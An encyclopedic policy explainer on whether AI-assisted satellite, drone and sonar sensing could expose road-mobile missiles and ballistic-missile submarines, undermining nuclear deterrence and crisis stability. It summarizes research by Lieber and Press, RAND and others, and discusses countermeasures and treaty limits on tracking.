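# Restraint on AI-enabled tracking of second-strike nuclear forces

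## Why hidden nuclear forces matter and why better tracking is feared

A second-strike force is the part of a country's nuclear arsenal that could survive an enemy's first strike and retaliate. Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on these forces, because neither side has much reason to attack if it expects devastating retaliation even after a first strike. The weapons most likely to survive are the ones an enemy cannot find, chiefly missiles on submarines and on trucks that can leave their bases and hide. Better satellites and underwater sensors, with machine learning to sort through their data, may make both easier to find. Some researchers have therefore proposed that nuclear powers agree to limit how they search for each other's hidden weapons.

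A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack that aims to leave the victim unable to retaliate to any serious degree. Governments protect their weapons from such a strike mainly by hardening and concealment. Hardening means putting a missile in a reinforced underground silo. The enemy knows exactly where the silo is, but has to land a warhead very close to it to destroy it. Submarines and trucks that carry missiles depend on concealment because they are easy to destroy once an enemy has found them.

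Countries also build more weapons, and more types of weapon, than they would need if all of them would survive an attack. The United States has silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain has only submarines. Russia and China also keep missiles on road-mobile launchers. The United States does not, because Americans would not accept nuclear weapons being driven through their cities, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours.

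### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose an attacker must destroy n weapons and has the same probability p of destroying each one, regardless of what happens to the others. The probability of destroying all of them is pⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows. On average, n(1 − p) weapons survive.

| Weapons to destroy | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all | Average number of survivors |
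|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 50 | 95% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 200 | 99% | 13% | 2 |

Russia deploys roughly 200 road-mobile missiles. To have a 90% chance of destroying all of even 50 weapons, an attacker would need a 99.8% chance of destroying each one. A single survivor can do enormous damage. A Russian ballistic-missile submarine carries 16 long-range nuclear missiles, each with an estimated four to six warheads.

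The attacker would also have to do several things at once. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) says it must destroy the silos, mobile launchers and submarines, intercept any missiles that survive, and finish before the victim can launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after it detects the attack but before the warheads land. Finding a mobile launcher is not enough, because it can drive away while the warhead is in flight. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND Corporation study, estimated that covering one launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads with a ten-minute flight time, even if the attacker knew the launcher's position at the moment of firing. The attacker also can't rehearse any of this against the real target. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who joined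 Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, doubted that a president would stake a nuclear war on an AI system's assurance that it had found every Chinese weapon.

Winter-Levy described two camps of strategists who disagree about the value of destroying most, but not all, of an enemy's arsenal. Most academics hold that destroying 90% is pointless because the remaining 10% would still cause a catastrophe. The "damage limitation" camp, whose view has long been US policy, thinks that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. It therefore cares more about the average number of surviving weapons than about the chance of destroying them all. A government that fears attack has to allow for the possibility that its opponent thinks this way.

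The weakest assumption in the calculation is that each weapon's chance of surviving is independent of the others'. This is fairly reasonable for silos. If one warhead breaks down in flight, the next one probably won't, so an attacker can raise a 90% chance of destroying a silo to 99% by aiming two warheads at it. But hidden weapons tend to share the same protection, and a method that finds one submarine may well find its sister ships. In the earlier example, the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 weapons. If instead a new sensor has a 95% chance of exposing all of them and a 5% chance of exposing none, the attacker's chance of destroying all 50 rises from 8% to 95%, although the average number of survivors is still 2.5. Real forces lie somewhere between these two cases. Shared failure can also help the defender, since a decoy that fools the attacker's software once may fool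 it every time.

States usually guard against a breakthrough in tracking by keeping several kinds of nuclear forces. If breakthroughs against mobile launchers and against submarines were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance, the chance of both would be one in a hundred. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory recommend preparing a wide range of weapons that do not share the same weaknesses, partly because existing forces change slowly. They concede that this could invite an arms race. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Variety would help less if the breakthrough came in general-purpose data analysis, which might improve the search for both mobile launchers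 and submarines.

### The argument that arsenals are becoming vulnerable

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have made the best-known case that disarming strikes are becoming feasible. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they recount that during the later Cold War each superpower had so many weapons, and missile guidance was so poor, that the victim of any such strike would have had plenty left to retaliate with. Their 2017 article "The New Era of Counterforce", which they summarized in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, argues that better accuracy has since undercut hardening and remote sensing has undercut concealment. Meanwhile the United States and Russia have cut their arsenals, leaving fewer targets to hit.

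Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. If the shots were independent, it would have taken 25 of the old warheads to match one of the new. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, an assessment of Lieber and Press's article, explains that using so many against one silo would have been hard because a warhead exploding off target could destroy or deflect the ones behind it, a problem that planners call fratricide. Modern warheads may still fail in flight, but they rarely miss, so an attacker can assign several to each silo. Greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads that explode high enough to cause little fallout. Lieber and Press think this weakens an old restraint on a first strike by removing the expectation that it would kill millions of civilians.

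Lieber and Press's case on sensing is less quantitative. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. They point out that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process the data and pass it to commanders much faster. They still call finding concealed forces a major challenge. Ludvik accepts the trend but thinks readers may overestimate how exposed these forces are. Because of secrecy, Lieber and Press had to rely on Cold War evidence about submarines, and they acknowledge in a footnote that their analysis of North Korea's road network does not apply to countries as large as Russia and China.

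So the claim about silos is better supported than the claim about hidden forces. If silos can no longer be relied on to survive, a country's ability to retaliate depends more on its hidden submarines and trucks, so any doubt about them matters more.

Pimpale argues that a large lead in AI could supply the missing capability. In his view, cost has protected these forces more than physics has. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, the missiles that survive a first strike have the cost advantage over the defense. If AI did most of the engineering and the interceptor cost $100,000, the defense would have the advantage, and the same savings would apply to satellites that look for launchers and submarines. He expects AI to be able to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. He extrapolates this from the share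 of aerospace work that is office work, and cheaper satellites would not by themselves overcome the physical obstacles to seeing through seawater.

### How tracking can be dangerous when nobody plans to strike

An attacker needs near certainty before a disarming strike makes sense, but its opponent can become alarmed on much weaker evidence. The concern is crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first in a crisis. A government may improve its tracking for limited reasons. The United States, for example, has been interested in following the mobile missiles of minor nuclear powers, but Geist and Lohn report that Russia and China fear the same technology could mature into a threat to their own missiles. Neither country can verify American intentions, and those intentions can change.

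Geist and Lohn based their study on three workshops in May and June 2017, which asked how AI might affect nuclear risk by 2040. Sixteen people, many of them RAND researchers, met in Santa Monica to work through scenarios such as a regional nuclear war and a Chinese arsenal that matched those of the United States and Russia. Nineteen met in San Francisco, including AI researchers from companies and universities and nuclear experts from the national laboratories. Fifteen met near Washington, including officials from the Army, the Pentagon and the State Department. Geist and Lohn concluded that tracking need not work well to do harm, because even a modest improvement in combining data about an enemy's missiles might substantially undermine that enemy's sense of security. They thought a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works, and participants agreed that the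 riskiest time would come just after AI made such a capability possible.

The experts agreed on much less than this might suggest. Geist and Lohn sorted their views into three camps:

- "Complacents" thought that the data would be too thin, and decoys too hard to tell from real launchers, for even an advanced AI to upset the nuclear balance by 2040.
- "Alarmists" thought that AI might well upset it, and that an opponent's belief in the system would be enough to cause trouble.
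- "Subversionists" stressed how easily an adversary can trick machine learning systems, for instance with small changes to an image that make the software misclassify it.

The last point divided the San Francisco workshop. A group made up mostly of nuclear experts concluded that AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a specialist in AI-generated fakes, replied that states could use such methods to hide their launchers. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Geist has since developed the idea that AI may aid deception more than detection and become a "fog of war machine". These are the opinions of small groups, and they predate today's AI models. Geist and Lohn suspected that they had heard too few Complacents, since the AI researchers who came were probably more interested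 in safety than most of their colleagues. The argument about perceptions is stronger than the forecasts because it requires only that a government be unsure whether its forces can be tracked.

AI makes it especially hard for governments to know whether a rival can track their forces. Everyone can see a new satellite constellation, but not better software for analyzing data that a country already collects. Winter-Levy pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview that a rival might therefore not know about a breakthrough and would not start on countermeasures. The same secrecy makes it hard to reassure a rival that wrongly suspects a breakthrough.

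Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call this kind of danger structural. People usually divide AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Structural risk comes from the way a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent but contested account, interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization and so helped start the war, although the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. Insecure second-strike forces are their leading example for AI. If better tracking made leaders fear losing their weapons, even leaders with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve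 any AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added that the plausibility of this scenario remained to be seen. If they are right about the mechanism, more reliable software would not help, and more responsible users would not help much. They conclude that such risks often call for states to change their behavior together.

### What an exposed state might do

The simplest response to a threatened arsenal is to enlarge it with more warheads, launchers and decoys. This is expensive, and it can look to the other side like preparation for a first strike. Geist and Lohn see Russia's Sarmat, a large silo-based missile with multiple warheads, as an example. Around 2000, Russia planned to scrap its heavy silo missiles and rely on mobile ones, but it seems to have changed its mind because it worried that the United States might learn to target the mobile missiles. But a large missile in a known location is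 a tempting target, so a country that depends on it has a strong incentive to fire before the enemy's warheads arrive.

Launch on warning of this kind keeps weapons from being destroyed on the ground, but it leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. A country that fears losing its arsenal is less free to doubt an alarm as he did. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), nuclear powers that edge toward hair-trigger alert must take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

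A government may also give lower-level commanders the authority to launch, in case an attack kills the leadership or cuts its communications. By most accounts, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system would have done this automatically if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff. Winter-Levy counts such delegation among the measures that make a second strike more secure and an accident more likely. He also mentions cutting radio contact with the launchers to avoid interception, and driving them faster. In a severe crisis, a government could also strike first, before it loses its weapons.

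Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the less confident a state is in its second strike, the more risk it will accept in putting AI into its nuclear systems. An algorithm that spots a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time to respond, which is especially valuable to a government that fears for its arsenal. But there is no large record of nuclear attacks to train it on, so developers would have to use simulated data. Operators who trust the system too much may also not question a warning the way Petrov did. Horowitz suggests that confidence in their own forces may be one reason why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed submarines and bombers, and he thinks that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted by automation.

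Horowitz presents this as a prediction that still needs testing, and parts of his article give reasons to doubt it. Militaries like to keep control of their most destructive weapons, and he is skeptical that AI surveillance will make a disarming strike practical, because so much else would have to go right. But a government can act on fears that later prove exaggerated. He also warns that the states least sure of their second strike may be the least willing to promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch.

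## Road-mobile missiles: how well they can be tracked and what limits would protect them

To destroy a missile launcher on the road, an attacker must detect a large vehicle, identify it as a launcher, follow it, and hit it before it drives clear of the explosion. The launcher survives if any step fails, so the attacker's chances of success at each step multiply. An attacker with a 95% chance at each step would destroy a given launcher about 81% of the time, and about 37 of Russia's roughly 200 launchers would survive.

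Radar satellites are the most useful sensors for tracking mobile missiles in peacetime. Radar works at night and through cloud, and a satellite can legally pass over Russia or China, which a spy drone cannot. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes from successive points along the satellite's path into a detailed image of the ground. Another technique, moving target indication, picks out vehicles by their motion.

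Machine learning can help sort the results. Winter-Levy said in the 80,000 Hours interview that the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of photographs to train software on. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss 2019), a report for the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, cites Project Maven as a precedent. The Pentagon set up Maven in 2017 to analyze drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State.

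Software can also combine data from different sources. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* predicts no breakthrough from any single sensor. It describes a system in which satellites, drones, security cameras, phone tracking and hacked computers each occasionally detect a launcher. Software must then determine whether two detections are of the same vehicle and where to look next.

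### Why gaps in coverage matter

If an attacker loses sight of a launcher driving at 50 km/h, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle whose radius grows by 50 km every hour, so the area to search grows with the square of the time since it was last seen.

| Time unseen | Farthest it could have gone | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.2 km | 55 square km |
| 10 minutes | 8.3 km | 218 square km |
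| 30 minutes | 25 km | 1,960 square km |
| 40 minutes | 33 km | 3,490 square km |

The warhead's flight time counts as time unseen unless the attacker can correct its course on the way. The RAND estimate of three warheads per launcher assumed a ten-minute flight and a known position at the moment of firing. If the last sighting was already 30 minutes old at firing, the area where the launcher could be would be 16 times larger and would take about 48 warheads to cover. Speed has the same effect as time, so a launcher that drives at 70 km/h instead of 50 nearly doubles the area.

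Real launchers can't move this freely because they mostly have to stay on roads. Russia's SS-27 missile is about 22 meters long and weighs 47 tonnes, and the nine-axle vehicle that carries North Korea's Hwasong-15 can't cross much of that country's terrain. On a single road with no junctions, a half-hour gap in tracking leaves only 50 km of road to search. Junctions add to the total, and a tunnel or shed gives the launcher somewhere to stop out of sight. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the areas an attacker has to search and bombard by orders of magnitude.

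### The North Korean test case

Lieber and Press estimated how much of North Korea's road network American and allied sensors could watch. According to Loss, they found that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90% of the roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Evenly spaced passes would come every 29 minutes, which is roughly the half-hour gap in the table. To close that gap, they added four radar drones outside North Korean airspace and four stealthy ones inside it. Together, the eight drones could watch about 97% of the roads continuously.

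That 97% is the share of roads in view, not the chance of destroying a launcher. Loss points out that Lieber and Press assumed the attacker would recognize any launcher its sensors saw. The 1991 Gulf War shows why this assumption matters. Coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 43 days, and their crews reported destroying about 80 launchers. The official survey of the air war could not confirm that any had been destroyed. Most, and perhaps all, of the targets were decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers on the sensors. Before the 2003 war, fifteen American intelligence agencies and commands mapped the roads and hiding places that Scud crews might use, but no Scuds appeared, so the preparation was never tested.

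Better software would reduce such mistakes, but launchers are so rare that even a small error rate is a problem. Suppose a program examines a million large vehicles, 200 of which are launchers. If it labeled every vehicle harmless, it would be 99.98% accurate but find no launchers. If it caught 99% of the launchers and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other vehicles, it would find 198 launchers and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The attacker would then have to look again to tell them apart, while the launchers kept moving.

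In 2019, Loss doubted that image recognition could become good enough, but the technology has since improved so much that this part of his case has weakened. His argument that nobody can test such a system under real conditions has held up better. An attacker can practice on launchers during an enemy's peacetime exercises, but not against decoys and routines that the enemy is saving for a war.

The North Korean result also doesn't transfer easily to larger countries, as Lieber and Press acknowledge. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea and Russia about 140 times. The same satellites would pass over both, but the continuous coverage depended on eight drones, which could not watch countries that large. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, adds that Russian and Chinese air defenses could shoot down most drones. Tracking launchers in those countries therefore depends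 mainly on having enough satellites. Pimpale thinks existing technology is sufficient to build a constellation that could follow trucks continuously across a whole country, and the United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a system in 2028. He does not think AI is the limiting factor, though it would help to combine images and speed up manufacturing.

### Whether hiders or seekers are gaining

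In a 2018 letter to an American Physical Society newsletter, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT objected that Lieber and Press had listed improvements in sensors without comparing them with improvements in hiding. Sensor networks may become more vulnerable to electronic warfare, for example, and satellites to attack. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas raised a similar objection in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), arguing that Lieber and Press, in discussing American submarines, had assumed that advances in sensing would favor the side searching for them.

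Lieber and Press agreed with Carr and MacDonald that countermeasures can work, but replied that hiding has become much harder. A few decades ago, an enemy had few ways to watch large areas deep inside another country. Crews now have to time their moves to avoid a growing number of radar satellites and guard against sensors an enemy might have planted beside the road. Lieber and Press expect rich countries to cope better than poor ones. That is plausible, but it still doesn't provide the comparison Carr and MacDonald asked for.

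In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) examined whether a proposed American radar satellite system could follow China's DF-31 launchers. He doubted that it could do so persistently if China took fairly simple countermeasures. But because the American arsenal was so large, he did not conclude that the launchers were safe. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023), also a study of radar satellites, argued that most research implicitly assumes that crews operate their launchers badly, and so greatly underestimates how hard the launchers are to track.

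### Cheap countermeasures and the dispute over AI

Lalwani and Winter-Levy think deterrence will probably hold, largely because a country can protect its launchers without matching its opponent's AI. It can, for instance, put netting over roads and build decoys. In a crisis it could also attack satellites to open gaps in coverage, though this would be highly provocative.

Decoys multiply the number of targets. An attacker that aimed three warheads at each of 200 launchers would need 600 warheads. If each launcher had nine convincing decoys, the attacker would need 6,000, almost four times the 1,550 deployed warheads that the New START treaty allowed each side. But a good decoy needs a crew and has to behave like a real launcher. Launchers also travel with support vehicles and have to receive orders by radio, so an attacker can look for more than a launcher's shape.

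Loss suggests several ways to fool the software. Crews could change a launcher's appearance so that it no longer matches the training images, or put launcher-shaped shells on ordinary trucks. A government might also slip corrupted images into its enemy's training data. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* describes a broader deception, in which AI-generated pictures, voices and intercepts would give a false impression of where a whole missile force is.

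Defenders can also jam radar satellites by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. With detailed knowledge of the receiver, they could create false echoes. But a jammer reveals its own position, so defenders would also need decoy jammers, as Pimpale notes.

He regards covered roads as the best defense, and describes how the contest might unfold:

- The defender covers a road with metal mesh fine enough to block radar, much as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves.
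- The attacker uses satellite cameras that look straight down through the mesh, so the defender adds opaque fabric.
- The attacker builds satellites with lasers that detect exhaust gas leaking from the tunnel. Satellites can already detect methane from industrial sites, but picking out one truck's exhaust would require far more sensitive instruments.
- The defender seals and ventilates the tunnels, or switches to electric launchers.

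The first two defenses might take only weeks or months. Mesh would block phone and GPS signals, so Pimpale expects governments to build a few hundred miles of it on remote state land rather than cover public roads. The later steps are expensive. The result would resemble the shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s, and the launchers would lose much of the advantage of being able to use any road.

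Even so, Pimpale accepts that many launchers would plausibly survive in a finished tunnel network. He disagrees with Lalwani and Winter-Levy mostly about timing. He thinks a country with a large lead in AI could find nearly all the launchers before the defenses were ready, especially if it developed its sensors in secret. He estimates that a full disarming capability would take two to five years to develop after a country gains a sufficient lead. But the American constellation is already public, and a defender that saw the satellites going up could build its first tunnels before the constellation was complete.

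Pimpale also argues that a surprise attack could destroy Russian and Chinese mobile launchers without tracking them, because both countries keep them in garrison at known locations in peacetime. He may overstate this for Russia. In *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, von Hippel (2017) wrote that Russia was putting a larger share of its mobile missiles in the field. The scenario also requires an attack without a preceding crisis. Von Hippel quotes William Perry, a former US defense secretary, who thought the real danger in the Cold War was blundering into nuclear war rather than a surprise attack.

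In a crisis, a government could send its launchers out of their garrisons. But according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and doing so could alarm an opponent enough to make it strike first. Better tracking would make the decision to disperse harder, because dispersal would protect the launchers less while looking just as threatening.

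### How treaties counted launchers without exposing them

Gottemoeller (2021), in *The Standstill Conundrum*, warned that new sensors and data analysis might make mobile missiles detectable. She had been the chief American negotiator of New START, which, like START I, dealt with the older problem of letting each side count the other's launchers without helping it target them.

Under START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, deployed road-mobile launchers normally had to stay in restricted areas of at most five square kilometers, with no more than ten launchers in each. From there, they could disperse over a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, slightly larger than North Korea. Satellites could therefore count the launchers at their bases, but the launchers could still hide in an emergency.

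New START, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints in its *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, relied more on records and inspections. It covered each mobile launcher from when the launcher first left the factory. Each side could base deployed launchers only at missile bases, and had 30 days to finish moving an undeployed one between facilities. The two governments exchanged full databases every March and September and notified each other of changes in between. Inspectors could visit the bases to check the numbers. Both sides kept coordinates and site diagrams from the public unless they agreed otherwise. Each side learned how many launchers the other had and where it based them, but the treaty's articles did not require either to reveal the current location of a launcher on patrol.

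Both sides also promised not to interfere with satellites that were verifying the treaty, and not to hide weapons in ways that impeded verification. The second promise had exceptions for concealment at missile bases and for shelters that protect weapons from the weather. This arrangement would be harder to maintain if satellites could watch continuously, because the ones that count launchers at a base could also track them after they leave. Some of the cheap defenses would also complicate verification, since jamming a radar satellite could break the promise not to interfere, and decoys or long covered roads away from a base could make an accurate count impossible. New START expired in February 2026, and any successor would have to specify which kinds of concealment it allowed.

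### What a limit on tracking would have to cover

Drones are the easiest part of tracking to limit. Two countries could agree to keep reconnaissance drones a set distance from each other's launcher bases and deployment areas, and each could check compliance with its own air defenses, although stealthy drones might escape notice. But flying a drone into another country's airspace is already illegal, so in peacetime the agreement would mainly restrict drones that look in from outside, which matter for a country as small as North Korea but can't see launchers deep inside Russia or China. A ban on planting sensors beside roads would have a similar weakness, since planting them is already espionage and governments do it secretly.

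For Russia and China, a useful limit would have to include satellites. Pimpale suggests a treaty could cap the size of constellations, which would in effect set a minimum gap between passes, but he doubts the leading country would have reason to sign. The same radar satellites follow ships and armies, and Lieber and Press argued in their 2018 reply that the United States would build better sensors for conventional war in any case. The United States also wants to be able to find North Korea's missiles. A cap would have to count commercial satellites too, because some can already image moving trucks.

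Limits on software would be even harder to verify than limits on satellites, which inspectors can count, because inspectors cannot tell from a photograph of a data center whether its computers are being used to search for launchers.

An agreement could instead limit the weapons. Pimpale notes that a submarine's missile on a flattened trajectory could travel 2,000 km in about ten minutes. If an agreement kept such missiles far enough away that their warheads took 30 minutes to arrive, each launcher could be anywhere in an area nine times as large, even if the attacker had seen it when the missiles were fired. Missile tests and submarine patrols are easier to monitor than software, though still not easy. The extra distance would protect launchers much less against a weapon that could change course in flight using new tracking data.

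## Ballistic-missile submarines: how well they can be found and proposals for protected waters

Seawater absorbs radar and most light, so satellites can see a submarine in port or on the surface but generally lose it once it dives. Hunters rely mainly on sonar because sound travels much farther underwater than light or radar. The main threat to a missile submarine at sea is an attack submarine, which hunts ships and other submarines and can follow its target for weeks.

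### How hunters find submarines

Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the listener. It shows only the direction of the sound, so the hunter has to maneuver or combine bearings from two places to work out the distance. Active sonar sends out pulses and detects their echoes. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, notes that a submarine can usually hear the pulses from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echoes, so it has a chance to avoid the hunter.

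Submarines have become so quiet that passive sonar often works only at short range. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. According to *Climate change and military power* (2024), warming seas are also shortening the range of sonar in most of the areas the paper covers.

The alternatives to sonar on ships and submarines have their own limits:

- A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the effect is too weak to detect except from nearby.
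- Its wake can disturb the surface enough for radar satellites to see in some conditions. Going slowly and deep weakens the disturbance, and Stefanick found no evidence that anyone can reliably track submarines this way in the open ocean.
- Long lines of microphones on the seabed are good at filtering out background noise, but they cover only the waters around them. They work best in straits, and an enemy can cut their cables.
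- An uncrewed vehicle would need to match a submarine's speed and endurance to follow it. Several vehicles could share the work, but their signals to each other might reveal them.

Machine learning can help pick a submarine's faint signal out of the noise, but false alarms are a problem, as they are with launchers. Stefanick writes that searching a large area can involve millions of decisions an hour about whether a sound is a submarine. If software made a million decisions an hour and raised a false alarm once in every 100,000, it would produce 240 false alarms a day. Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more submarines. Past a certain density of false alarms, tracking software loses its targets even with unlimited computing power.

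### How fast the search area grows

A submarine on patrol might travel at 5 knots (about 9 km an hour). If a hunter loses contact, the area where the submarine could be grows with the square of the time since contact was lost, as it does for a mobile launcher.

| Time since contact | Farthest it could have gone | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 nautical miles | 79 square nautical miles |
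| 6 hours | 30 nautical miles | 2,800 square nautical miles |
| 1 day | 120 nautical miles | 45,000 square nautical miles |
| 3 days | 360 nautical miles | 407,000 square nautical miles |

After one day, the area where the submarine could be is somewhat larger than North Korea, and the submarine is not confined to roads. An attack submarine searching at 10 knots, able to detect its target up to 5 nautical miles away on either side, would cover 100 square nautical miles an hour. By then the area is growing by about 3,800 square nautical miles an hour, so it would take 38 attack submarines to search it as fast as it grows. The United States had 50 attack submarines in 2022 for all missions in all oceans.

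Even in an enclosed sea, where the area to be searched stops growing, a submarine can move into water that the searcher has already covered. In the simplest model, the chance of finding it is 1 − e^(−t/T), where t is the time spent searching and T is the time it takes to cover the area once. One full pass gives a 63% chance, and reaching 95% takes three times as long. An attacker trying to find a whole fleet would also have to keep track of the submarines it had already found while looking for the rest.

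A hunter that waits outside a port and follows a submarine out avoids most of this problem. The US Navy did this during the Cold War, when its submarines were much quieter than Soviet ones. Stefanick thinks the US Navy is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China. A hunter can't reliably trail a submarine that is just as quiet and fast, because the hunter would have to speed up and make noise to work out how far away the submarine is.

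### Why forecasts of transparent oceans disagree

Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues gave the best-known warning in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a report for the Australian National University. They looked ahead to the 2050s, when the next generation of missile submarines will be in service. At a workshop in 2019, they chose ten developments that could affect detection, such as better batteries, and judged how strongly each would influence the others. For example, they gave a 75% chance that good enough underwater communication would lead to good enough uncrewed vehicles. They gave a 90% chance that the oceans would become transparent if a country could combine its sensors into a dense network.

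Bradbury and colleagues entered these judgments, along with evidence from scientific papers, into a program called Intelfuze. It uses subjective logic, a form of probability that also records how uncertain each estimate is. They found that the oceans were "likely" or "very likely" to become transparent by the 2050s. Better methods of hiding lowered the probability only from "very likely" to "likely", and they concluded that avoiding detection might become impossible.

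The result depends heavily on how the model is set up. Of the 13 links between developments, 12 push toward transparency and only one pushes against it. One link also comes close to assuming the answer. Under that link, if new sensors can detect the next generation of quiet submarines, sensing technology will very likely be good enough to detect large objects underwater, but the main dispute is whether physics allows such sensors. Williams (2020), who co-wrote the report, described the model as inherently subjective in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* and expected to revise it as evidence came in. The report's definition of transparency also required only that sensors could detect a submarine, which is much less than following a whole fleet.

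Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, started from the physics instead. He made rough calculations of what each proposed technology could detect, and described the results in *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, a talk on the research:

- Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that currently limit detection.
- Satellites and lasers would need improvements far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future.
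- AI could improve passive sonar, but the algorithms in the unclassified literature point to gradual progress.

Sanchez concluded that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. His findings on satellites and lasers depend on the properties of seawater, so they should stay valid longer than his finding on AI. Algorithms change quickly and navies keep their best ones secret, although any algorithm can only work with the sound that reaches the sensor.

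In Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), Bruce Jones and David Victor also conclude that physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), they doubt that AI can link underwater devices into the kind of networks that find and attack targets on land, and expect stealth to matter more than connectivity. In *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), Jones said that crossing the Atlantic or Pacific uses up much of an uncrewed vehicle's energy and computing power. In the same article, Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute expected growing fleets of such vehicles to make the seabed more transparent over time.

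David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, expects much faster change. He thinks that by the 2030s, many transmitters and receivers on ships, aircraft and uncrewed vessels could locate submarines in real time. Spreading the receivers out would help because a submarine that hears a pulse would not know where the receivers are. But covering an ocean would take many of them, and a country could attack the vessels in a war. For the next two decades, the physical analyses are better evidence than the Australian model. They are less useful for the 2050s because they can't assess kinds of sensor that nobody has thought of yet.

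### Whose submarines, and where

Cote (2019) argues in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that how easily missile submarines can be found depends on whose they are, who is hunting them, and where. American missile submarines need no escort and sail straight into the Atlantic and Pacific, where Stefanick estimates that they have tens of millions of square kilometers to hide in. Russian and Chinese submarines leave from ports close to American allies, whose sensors can detect them as they leave. To reach the open Pacific, most Chinese submarines would have to pass through straits such as the one between Okinawa and Miyako, which is about 250 km wide.

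The Soviet Union responded by keeping its submarines in bastions, nearby seas defended by ships, aircraft and attack submarines. The Diplomat's *Why China's SSBN Force Will Fall Short for the Foreseeable Future* (2019), a summary of Cote's article, says this was very expensive because it tied up so much of the fleet. Cote thought China was in a similar position, with even worse geography. However, China's submarines are improving. Stefanick cites a retired US Navy intelligence officer who testified in 2018 that they were already too quiet for the United States to be highly certain of finding them in a crisis.

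Stefanick argues that new sensors will do more to protect bastions than to threaten them. Sensors are easier to install and repair near home, and a hunter that enters a bastion becomes a target itself. Suppose a hunter takes an average of 30 days to find a missile submarine and an average of 30 days to stray within range of any given seabed sensor. The defender then has a 50% chance of detecting the hunter first with one sensor, and a 90% chance with nine. The missile submarine can also sail past the sensors to expose a hunter following it.

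According to the National Security Policy Center (2026), China's "Transparent Ocean" program has five layers: satellites, surface platforms, underwater platforms, a seabed network of cables and sensors, and an AI system called the "Deep Blue Brain" that combines their data. Asia Times mentions Chinese articles claiming that such a system would cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%, a figure that Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute treat with caution. In testimony to a US commission on China, Horowitz (2026) expected China's undersea build-up to be most challenging in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait. That would endanger American attack submarines near China much more than American ballistic-missile submarines in the open ocean.

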